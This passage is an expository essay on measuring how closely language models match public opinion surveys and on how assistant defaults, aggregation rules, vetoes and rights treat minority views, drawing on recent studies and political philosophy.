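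Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move. For Model A, 30% of answers have to move one step, which gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. For Model B, 30% have to move three steps, which gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Many papers turn the distance W into a score, 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers and 1 is a perfect match. With four possible answers, Model A scores 0.90 and Model B scores 0.70.

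Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers, so it also works for questions without one. It compares the public's shares P and the model's shares Q with their average, M:

√( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

For Model A, the "never" and "rarely" terms are zero because the shares are equal. The average share is 0.55 for "sometimes" and 0.15 for "always". The first sum is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) = 0.116, and the second is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) = 0.244. Half of each adds up to 0.180, and the square root of that is 0.42. Identical distributions get 0, and distributions with no answers in common get 1. Some papers leave out the square root and call the result a divergence, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

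The choice of measure can change the ranking. Model B is further from the public than Model C by Wasserstein distance, but closer by Jensen-Shannon distance. Model D is closer than both on every measure, although it gives all four answers equally often and so contains no information about what people think of eating meat. A model's closeness to public opinion therefore means little unless it beats this uniform baseline.

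### The first measurements

Later work largely follows the method Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They measured the next-token probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to the answer choices, and scored how closely these matched the responses of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65.

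All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. OpenAI's models matched people less well after training on human feedback. The base model davinci scored 0.79 against political moderates, while text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, scored 0.71. The drop was larger for very conservative Americans (0.77 to 0.66) than for liberals (0.77 to 0.72).

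The model text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approving of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates, so in effect it had a majority default with those two groups as its reference population. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group modestly improved the match with that group's views, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

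Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training, using questions from international surveys and a 120-item personality test. The Jensen-Shannon distance between Llama 2 13B and American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and for Gemma 7B from 0.36 to 0.52. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so even the base models were further from Americans than Japanese respondents were.

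The distance grew in 23 of the study's 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that result because OpenAI no longer offered the original models, and they couldn't confirm that the two replacements were a true before-and-after pair.

### Acting as a respondent or estimating the split

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of how closely models match public opinion often conflict because they test two different abilities. A model emulates the public when it answers as one respondent at a time, and the spread of opinion comes from many such answers. It estimates public opinion when it states the percentages directly. A model that copies the spread of opinion by default needs to emulate, while one that tells users how opinion is divided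 needs to estimate.

They tested both abilities on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey, for the US public and six groups within it, such as Republicans and Protestants. They used three base models and their chat versions, which the developers had trained further to work as assistants. For emulation, the models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's four answers. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's real answers.

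| Model | Estimating: base | Estimating: chat | Emulating: base | Emulating: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.142 | – | – |

The uniform baseline is 0.271. All three chat versions did far worse than this as respondents, even though the researchers had made their output more random to encourage variety. The base models did better, but beat the baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 when the researchers used Wasserstein distance, so their mistakes were mild.

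The chat versions also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

Training a model to be an assistant therefore seems to damage the ability a distributional default needs, though it usually makes the model better at reporting opinion. Even the best estimator, Claude Opus 4.6, misplaced about one answer in seven. In Pew's American surveys on homosexuality, the most common answer led by only one or two points, so an estimate this rough could show that opinion is divided but not which answer is ahead. These results may not hold for the largest models, whose developers don't release the base versions for testing.

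*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found the same advantage for estimation in GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers used 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they compared having the model answer 20 times as a member of the group with asking it once for the group's percentages. Asking once came closer to the real answers in 77% of cases. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far more than real people do. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen summaries of the survey during training, since the data came out several months before its training cutoff. Seeing them would help it estimate the percentages without understanding the groups.

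### When what a model reports differs from what it answers

A model's estimate of a group's opinion can also conflict with the answer it gives when asked to play a member of that group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three open models on the World Values Survey, using a version that covers 66 countries and regions. The researchers asked each model to estimate what percentage of people in a given country chose each answer. Separately, they had it answer as a typical person from that country and recorded its next-token probabilities. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions.

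The stated percentages were closer to people's real answers, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on the Wasserstein scale, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the next-token probabilities. Neither matched the spread of people's answers, which Liu and colleagues measured on a scale from 0, where only one answer is given, to 1, where all answers are equally common. People's answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, which made countries look more divided than they are, while the next-token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51, which made them look much more united than they are.

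### High scores by accident

Because the stated percentages are too even, a model can score well against a country it knows little about. When Liu and colleagues didn't name a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages among 66 countries and regions, even though the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, so any model that gives nearly even percentages will resemble them, as Model D would in the meat example.

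Liu and colleagues propose scoring a blend of the two distributions:

blend = w × next-token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

They choose the weight w so that the blend usually has the same most likely answer as the next-token probabilities. Averaged over six models and three sets of survey questions, this agreement rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the total variation distance from people's answers grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. For OLMo-3.1-32B, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth. The blend describes the model more accurately but doesn't change the answers it gives. It also assumes that the model always gives its most likely answer, which is true only if the developer has turned off random sampling.

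The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion on real data. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories and concluded that models consistently fail to represent religious opinion. On the Wasserstein scale, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop. But by Jensen-Shannon divergence, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well on both kinds of question, and Gemini did slightly better on those that mentioned religion.

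Shankar and colleagues also found that the language of the question matters. When they asked Gemma 3 about religion in Sinhala instead of English, its divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32. Hellinger distance, another measure that ignores the order of answers, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. Asking in Chinese helped a small version of Llama 3.2 much less in matching Taiwanese opinion. Its divergence stayed above 0.8 in both English and Chinese, close to the maximum of 1.

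Rewording a question or reordering its answers can change the result too. Shankar and colleagues cite a finding by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that such scores can reverse entirely depending on the prompt's format and the choice of questions. Some models also favour an answer because of its position in the list, so Grief-Albert and colleagues had models reply in their own words. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their tests with other prompts and with the answers in a different order, and their main results held. A developer who ran only one version of each question wouldn't know whether a poor match came from the model's opinions or from the format.

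### Matching each question but not the connections between them

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the connections between people's opinions, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They told a small model, Phi-3, which group to speak for, and compared its answers with those of OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions.

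OpinionGPT matched the spread of answers to individual questions better for eight of the ten groups. The researchers also measured how strongly each pair of questions was related across the groups, for example whether groups that value family more also value authority more. They compared these relationships in the models' answers with those in people's answers, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. OpinionGPT scored 0.09, and the model told which group to speak for scored 0.16. Two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999 against each other, so survey noise doesn't explain the low scores.

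When the researchers grouped the questions into 12 broad topics, the instructed model's score rose to 0.24 and OpinionGPT's fell to about zero. A developer who tested only one question at a time would have chosen OpinionGPT. The study can't show whether a simulated individual would hold a believable set of views, because it compared the average answers of only ten groups. A larger model might do better.

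### Newer models

Most of these studies used models that are small or more than a year old. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested how well Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predict the survey answers of groups within European countries. Imam also trained a model for this task. On questions that were new to that model, the average total variation distance, where lower means a closer match, was 0.033 for Opus 5.5, 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.047 for Imam's model.

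These errors are much smaller than the 0.142 that Claude Opus 4.6 got on American economic questions, but the task was easier. Imam gave the models the national result for each question, and they had only to predict how a group, such as women or people in a certain age group, would differ from it. Repeating the national result for every group gave an error of about 0.056 on a larger set of new questions. The newer Claude models therefore cut this already small error by perhaps two-fifths.

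On a separate set of opinion surveys, Imam counted how often each model correctly predicted whether a group would choose an answer more or less often than the country as a whole. Opus 5 was right 83% of the time and Opus 5.5 81%, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model that used each group's past differences from the national result. Imam's company sells a product that uses the model in the comparison and keeps its training data secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. But the company has little reason to exaggerate how well Claude does.

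Past surveys can match a group's current opinions about as closely as a model does. On surveys from after the release of Imam's base model, adding the group's last known difference from the national figure to the latest national figure gave a distance of 0.041. Imam's trained model scored 0.046, and the Claude models scored 0.037 to 0.039. Where pollsters repeat a question every few years, a developer could get most of the accuracy from the polls themselves.

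### Raising the match

The most direct way to improve the match is to train the model on survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, and about 1,500 questions from OpinionQA. The training pushed the probability of each answer letter towards the share of people who chose that answer. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model's answers more random, by the single amount that worked best, reduced the distance only to 0.17. More randomness evens out the probabilities but can't change their order, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer.

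Training a model on a few groups it matches badly can make it match other groups worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three open models, from the United States, Poland and China, with World Values Survey answers from 63 groups in three countries. None of the models matched its home country best. The worst match was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and China, though Qwen3-4B was also the smallest of the three models.

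The researchers then trained the models on the five groups each had matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. For the Polish model, Bielik, the distance fell by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five groups. But the groups it matched worst were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans. A developer who checked only the groups used in training would have missed this change.

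*Demographic Pluralism* describes a method that needs no survey answers. For each question and country, it works in five steps:

1. A language model picks the characteristics that matter for the question, such as education or religion, in addition to age and gender.
2. The method combines them into groups, using public population statistics, and discards unlikely combinations.
3. A language model writes several different points of view for each group.
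4. A model predicts the percentages for each answer from each point of view.
5. The method averages the predictions within each group and then across the groups.

The researchers tested the new method with four open models on 2,088 questions across 131 countries. Its best version cut the Jensen-Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on text from different communities. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.391 when the researchers just named the country, 0.355 with Modular Pluralism and 0.268 with the new method. The new method also beat training on real survey answers for three of the four models, but survey training did much better for Mistral-7B, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292.

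Counting every group equally gave a slightly closer match than weighting groups by their share of the population. The authors explain that the predictions were less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave the worst predictions the most influence. This is awkward for a developer who copies the public to give everyone an equal say, because the more accurate version gives members of small groups more influence than members of large ones.

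Another approach tries to prevent later training from narrowing a model's answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) presents a training method intended to keep a model's outputs varied and let examples in the prompt steer the model. The researchers tested calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs, on tasks from sources they hadn't used in training. Models trained this way were the best calibrated in 9 of 15 comparisons with base models and ordinary chat models. The ordinary chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons.

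Models trained with the method usually followed examples in the prompt about as well as base models did, and rarely much better. On tasks with free-text answers, they did as well as the base model in 28 cases, better in four and worse in one. The method seems mainly to preserve an ability that ordinary assistant training weakens, so how closely a trained model matches public opinion still depends on its base model.

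### New questions and open-ended answers

Gains from survey training carry over best to related subjects. Jo trained separate models on single topics, such as religion or the environment, and tested each on the others. The match to public opinion improved in all but one combination. The gains were largest on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID, and on questions about technology use after training on opinions of AI and technology companies.

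Imam's results suggest that the trained model's advantage may not extend to new kinds of surveys. The model was 12% more accurate than the statistical model on new questions, but almost all of these came from the same families of surveys as its training data. When Imam tried an earlier version on a transport operator's survey, its adjustments made the predictions worse than the national figure, with a distance of 0.062 instead of 0.051. Imam's solution is to use some of a new survey's real answers to decide whether to trust the model's adjustments. A developer would therefore need to poll people on at least some questions of each new kind.

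Open-ended answers are harder still to match, and they are closer to what an assistant produces. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. On questions it hadn't seen, the total variation distance fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which the model produced none of the answers people had given fell from about 30% to 20%. Jo could afford to train on only a tenth of the questions, so more data might help.

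The training also changed the model in ways Jo hadn't intended. After learning from the opinion surveys, it did worse on a test of general knowledge. After learning from *Family Feud*, it did better on that test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without their punchlines. Jo suspects it had learned to keep its answers short.

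## What happens to minority positions

Even if a model reproduced public opinion exactly, its developer would still have to decide how to treat people who disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of a population answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. The table shows how often users would hear the minority's answer under each default. The rows on preference training assume that raters also split 70/30 and that the starting model gave both answers equally often.

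| Default | How often users hear the 30% view |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | Never |
| Median person | Never |
| Preference training, optimisation strength 1 | 30% of conversations |
| Preference training, optimisation strength 5 | 1.4% of conversations |
| Preference training, optimisation strength 10 | 0.02% of conversations |
| Distributional default | 30% of conversations |
| Overton pluralism | Every reply, if the view counts as reasonable |

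The median-person default protects minorities less than the meat example suggests. It gave a middle answer there only because no answer had a majority. When more than half the people give the same answer, that answer is the median. The mean always moves towards the minority's answer. If 30% answered 1 and 70% answered 9, the mean would be 6.6, but the assistant would still never tell anyone that eating meat is nearly always wrong.

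### Losing every time

Saunders defended lottery voting for the sake of groups that always lose under majority rule. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano calls such a group a "persistent minority" and gives the example of indigenous peoples within larger societies. He distinguishes this problem from that of a cruel majority, because the majority may sincerely try to treat the group well, but by standards the group doesn't share.

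A majority default could easily create persistent minorities, because one assistant answers questions about nearly everything. Someone whose religion is rare in their country might get the majority's answers on food, dress, marriage, burial and raising children. Even if none of these answers were hostile, the person might never hear their own view from the assistant.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, worried about the majority's power over thought as well as law. In *Democracy in America*, he observed that a king can punish what people do, while a majority also affects what they are willing to think. He expected people in an equal society to distrust individual authorities and trust the majority, which would give them ready-made opinions and spare them the work of forming their own. An AI that defaults to majority opinion would supply such opinions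 to anyone who asked.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that unpopular opinions should stay in circulation because they may be true or partly true. Even if an unpopular opinion is false, people who never have to answer it end up holding the correct view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. By Mill's argument, an AI that defaults to the majority view also harms users who agree with the majority.

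A distributional default does somewhat better by this standard, though each user still hears only one side. Overton pluralism does better still, but it might not have completely satisfied Mill, who thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. An assistant that summarises every side in the same even tone is a poor substitute for a convinced opponent.

The best argument for minorities here seems to be in Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill accepted that the minority must lose when a parliament has to decide something, but he argued that it should still have representatives there. A chat assistant's users don't need to reach a common decision, so the assistant lacks even a parliament's reason for overruling the minority.

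### Averaging people's moral weights

Some AI systems do have to decide. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, made the proposal for driverless cars that Feffer and colleagues went on to criticise. It draws on 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website, and it has four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of crash outcomes, which differ in features such as the number of victims and their ages.
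2. Use each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature.
3. Combine everyone's weights into a single set.
4. When the car faces a crash, use the combined weights to work out how people would rank the possible outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The car would use the method only when it had no technical way to avoid the crash and the law didn't settle the matter.

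An outcome's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a feature of the outcome and each w is its weight. In the third step, the method averages the weights across the population. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that after this step, every common voting rule they consider, including the Borda and Copeland rules, accepts the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights. They present this as an advantage because it spares the designer a difficult choice between rules. It also means that none of these rules, applied in the fourth step, can restore a minority's influence if the averaging has removed it.

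Feffer and colleagues measured how much influence the averaging removes. Their model divides the population into a majority and a minority, whose share is α, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow. If crashes of every kind are equally likely, the share of crashes the groups disagree about is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Groups whose arrows are 60 degrees apart disagree about a third of crashes.

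The averaged weights form a third arrow between the other two. If the groups' arrows are φ degrees apart, the averaged arrow lies ψ degrees from the majority's, where

tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed crashes. For a 30% minority with φ = 120 degrees, tan ψ = 0.26/0.55, so ψ is about 25 degrees and the minority wins 25/120, or 21%, of disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Share of crashes in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
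|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |

The minority's shortfall grows with the disagreement, because arrows that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel, and what remains points the majority's way. When the arrows are 150 degrees apart, a 30% minority disagrees with the majority in about five out of six crashes and wins only about one in eight of those disputes. If the car instead followed one randomly chosen person, the minority would win 30% of disputes at any angle.

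The minority does worse if people report their weights strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal the majority's true weights. A 30% minority's best move is to report an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one. The majority's best reply is an arrow tilted about 25 degrees the other way, which exactly cancels the minority's influence, so the majority wins every dispute.

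If the true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart, this outcome is stable, meaning that neither group could do better by changing its report. Beyond that angle, there is no stable outcome. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members needn't conspire, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

Few survey respondents know that much, and visitors to the Moral Machine website chose between crashes and never stated weights. The case where people answer honestly is therefore more relevant to a developer. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences, which isn't true of real groups, but Feffer and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more varied populations.

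Taking the median weight for each feature would stop any single person from gaining by lying. But in this two-group model, the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone were honest, because the median would always come from one of its members. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough, and also want people with opposing values to have ways to talk to one another.

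### Keeping or discarding dissent

In preference training, developers must similarly decide what to do with raters who disagree with the rest. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several options in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity, which covers rudeness, threats and attacks on groups. Their scores differed in 85% of cases.

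The researchers trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

| Treatment of disagreement | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Use only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

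Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Majority voting did barely better than using only one rater's ratings.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but some of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from the amount of data, since it probably gave the models more training examples than taking one rating per reply. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both leave one rating per reply, and averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two raters give a reply 2 and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so the average still reflects the third rater's disagreement. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment because the researchers broke the tie at random when three raters chose three different ratings.

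The experiment has other limits. The seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and their makers had removed or left out the usual safety training, so their toxicity could fall further than a commercial assistant's could. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring on only 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time.

The dissenting raters weren't necessarily members of a social minority. In a separate test, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, so the choice of raters made a difference. But women disagreed with one another as much as men did, and no group of raters had a single opinion for a model to learn. The study doesn't show that minority opinions survive training, because it measured how rude the models were, not which views they expressed.

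A model can also lose minority views when it summarises opinion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want language models to condense thousands of public comments so that large groups can discuss policy. They warn that training text and model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views, citing earlier studies but giving no figure for the loss. An Overton-pluralistic reply is also a summary of opinion, so a developer who chose that default to protect minorities would need to check which views the model leaves out.

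### Number, vulnerability and expertise

People use "minority" for groups with quite different claims on an assistant. Some groups are minorities only in number, such as the people in a city who want to keep a street open to cars. They have a claim to a fair hearing even if they are wrong and nobody mistreats them. This is the claim that proportional methods serve best.

A vulnerable group's claim to protection from harm doesn't depend on its size. Gay people are a small minority everywhere, but Black South Africans were a majority under apartheid, and women are about half of humanity. Some small groups, such as the very rich, are hardly vulnerable. A survey that gives a vulnerable group its exact share of the answers may do nothing to protect it.

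Experts are nearly always a minority, but their views deserve extra weight because of their evidence. On whether executions deter murder, an assistant should usually follow the few people who have studied the question rather than opinion polls. But a criminologist's opinion on whether murderers deserve to die counts for no more than anyone else's.

These claims can conflict. Experts have sometimes harmed a vulnerable group, as when American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder. So before giving a minority more weight, a developer has to know which claim the group is making and whether that claim applies to the question.

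### Harmful views, whether rare or common

A proportional default spreads harmful minority views, while a majority default entrenches harmful majority views. Which does more damage depends partly on how often majorities are right. Suppose that each question has two answers, one of them harmful, that 70% of people hold the majority view on each question, and that the majority view is harmless 90% of the time. A majority default then gives the harmful answer in 10% of conversations, and a proportional default gives it in 34% (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7).

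In this simple model, the majority default produces fewer harmful answers whenever majorities are right more often than wrong. But its mistakes all fall on the same questions and probably harm the same people. Repeating a mistake to everyone who asks may also win the majority more supporters. A small group targeted by a harmful majority view could reasonably prefer the lottery, even though it produces more harmful answers overall.

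Changing how opinions are counted can't solve both problems. A developer might stop the assistant from voicing any view with less than, say, 35% support. That would exclude the view that children need physical punishment, which roughly 30% of the world's adults hold. It would also exclude the view that homosexuality is morally acceptable, which 20% of Americans expressed to Pew in March 2025, while allowing the view that it is morally wrong, which 39% expressed.

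A cut-off also cannot stop a harmful majority without silencing its opponents. About 62% of people in the 28-country estimate condemn homosexuality. A cut-off high enough to exclude their view would also exclude the view of the other 38%. Any rule based only on numbers has this defect, because it treats equally large tolerant and intolerant majorities the same way. Somebody has to judge the content of the views to tell them apart.

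### Thresholds and vetoes

Better rules can still reduce the damage. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide which options a society should permit, using people's rankings and their statements about which options they find acceptable. The simplest rule permits anything that enough people accept, but it can't distinguish scattered objections from the shared objection of a particular group.

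One alternative gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and ranks it below more than a share 1 − s of the options. To block the option it likes least, a group therefore needs more than a third of the population when there are three options, and more than a tenth when there are ten.

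Suppose an assistant could condemn homosexuality, defend it, or describe both views, and 62% of people want the condemnation while 38% want the defence. Everyone accepts the description, but neither side accepts the other's preferred reply. A rule that permits whatever half the people accept would allow the condemnation. Under the proportional veto, the 38% can block the condemnation and the 62% can block the defence, so only the description remains. A 30% minority would be too small to block anything.

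The veto depends on who writes the list of replies. If the developer adds a second wording of the condemnation, the 38% can block only one of the two. Dong and colleagues also propose a stronger version, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option instead of with the whole population. It would block both wordings, but if there were four, the same calculation would leave one unblocked. Near-duplicate replies cause the same weakness in preference training.

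Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 319 ethical prompts, for which people had ranked four AI-written replies and could mark any as unacceptable. On 50 prompts, requiring half the raters to accept a reply let through at least one that a minority was entitled to veto. On 52, the proportional veto alone let through a reply that fewer than half accepted. Neither happened under the stronger version.

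On 175 of the 319 prompts, at least one reply was acceptable to every rater, so a developer who looks for such replies may often not need to choose between the majority and the minority. Marking a reply as unacceptable was optional, though, so some of this agreement may come from raters who skipped that step.

A veto also gives power to groups that want to harm others. If 38% of a population found any respectful reply about gay people unacceptable, the veto could help them block such replies.

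### Rights that opinion cannot override

Many democracies handle this problem by not letting the majority decide some questions. In 1940, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a school could expel Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the court reversed itself. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a bill of rights exists to place certain subjects beyond the reach of majorities.

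The equivalent for an assistant would be a short list of views it won't express as its own, whatever the polls show, such as the view that some people deserve less legal protection because of their religion or sexuality. This deals with harmful views of either kind, which no method of counting opinions can do. It also resolves the objection that Kazeev and Phan's floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness wouldn't stop an assistant from calling same-sex relationships immoral.

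The developer writes the list, though, and a company has a weaker claim to do so than a constitutional convention or a court. Judges can also get rights wrong, as the 1940 ruling shows. Keeping the list short and public limits the developer's power, but a short list does not help minorities whose rights are not at stake. A vegan who never hears the case against eating meat has lost something, but few people would call hearing it a right.

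### More weight for those most affected

Another protection is to count some people's opinions more. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Suppose 62% of a population condemn homosexuality, 33% are straight people who don't, and 5% are gay people who don't. Each gay person's answer would have to count more than 5.8 times as much as a straight person's to overturn the majority (62 − 33 = 29, and 29 ÷ 5 = 5.8).

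Somebody would have to choose that number. Asking people to state their own stake wouldn't help much, since religious conservatives may sincerely believe that the morals of their whole society are at risk. A more modest version seems workable, in which a developer asks people whether a reply describes them fairly and treats their objections as a reason to revise it, without counting their answers as votes.

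### Compromises that people find fair

Developers can also use a rule for finding a compromise between groups. Economists have several such rules, which differ in how much they protect the worst-off group. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the highest total benefit. The Nash product multiplies the groups' benefits, so an option that leaves one group with almost nothing scores badly. The maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the option that is best for the worst-off group.

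*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer compromises that maximise the sum of the groups' benefits or the product. Americans were asked to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everybody. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

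When the Nash product and the sum favoured different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When people had charts to help them compare the proposals, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%. People also preferred the product to the maximin rule where those two differed. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite found that people would rather maximise the total than help the worst-off group regardless of how much others lose. Most people seem to want a compromise that leaves nobody with almost nothing, but they don't want the worst-off group to decide everything.

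The groups in this experiment were all the same size. The Nash product protects small groups much less, because each group's benefit is raised to the power of its share of the population. Suppose one option gives the majority a benefit of 100 and the minority 1, while a compromise gives both groups 60. If the groups are equal in size, the compromise scores 60 and the other option scores 10. If the minority is 10% of the population, the compromise still scores 60, but the other option scores about 63 and is chosen.

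| Rule | Choice if the minority is 30% | Choice if the minority is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Majority's option (70.3 against 60) | Majority's option (90.1 against 60) |
| Nash product | Compromise (60 against 25.1) | Majority's option (63.1 against 60) |
| Maximin | Compromise (60 against 1) | Compromise (60 against 1) |

In this example, the product stops protecting the minority once it falls below about 11% of the population. To protect a very small group, a developer would need either a right or the maximin rule, which the participants liked less. The experiment also offered only benefits, measured in money, time or years of life. Participants might judge differently if a proposal harmed someone, or if the groups disagreed about right and wrong instead of wanting more of the same thing.

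Majorities sometimes vote for compromises that require them to give something up. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In most groups, one player started with more coins than the other three. Players could pay coins into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution scheme paid it out. The researchers trained an AI to design a scheme that players would vote for.

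The winning scheme paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they had contributed, which partly made up for starting with fewer coins. It gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 66% of the vote against a simpler scheme of equal shares, and 61% against another that paid people in proportion to the number of coins they put in.

Koster and colleagues also tested a scheme designed with simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players. It got only 43% of the vote overall, even though it favored three of the four players in those groups. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. The poorer players had a practical reason to treat the minority of one fairly, because they needed that player's money. Users of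 a chat assistant rarely need anything from vegans or members of a small religion, so they would have no such reason to vote for a default that took those groups' views into account.
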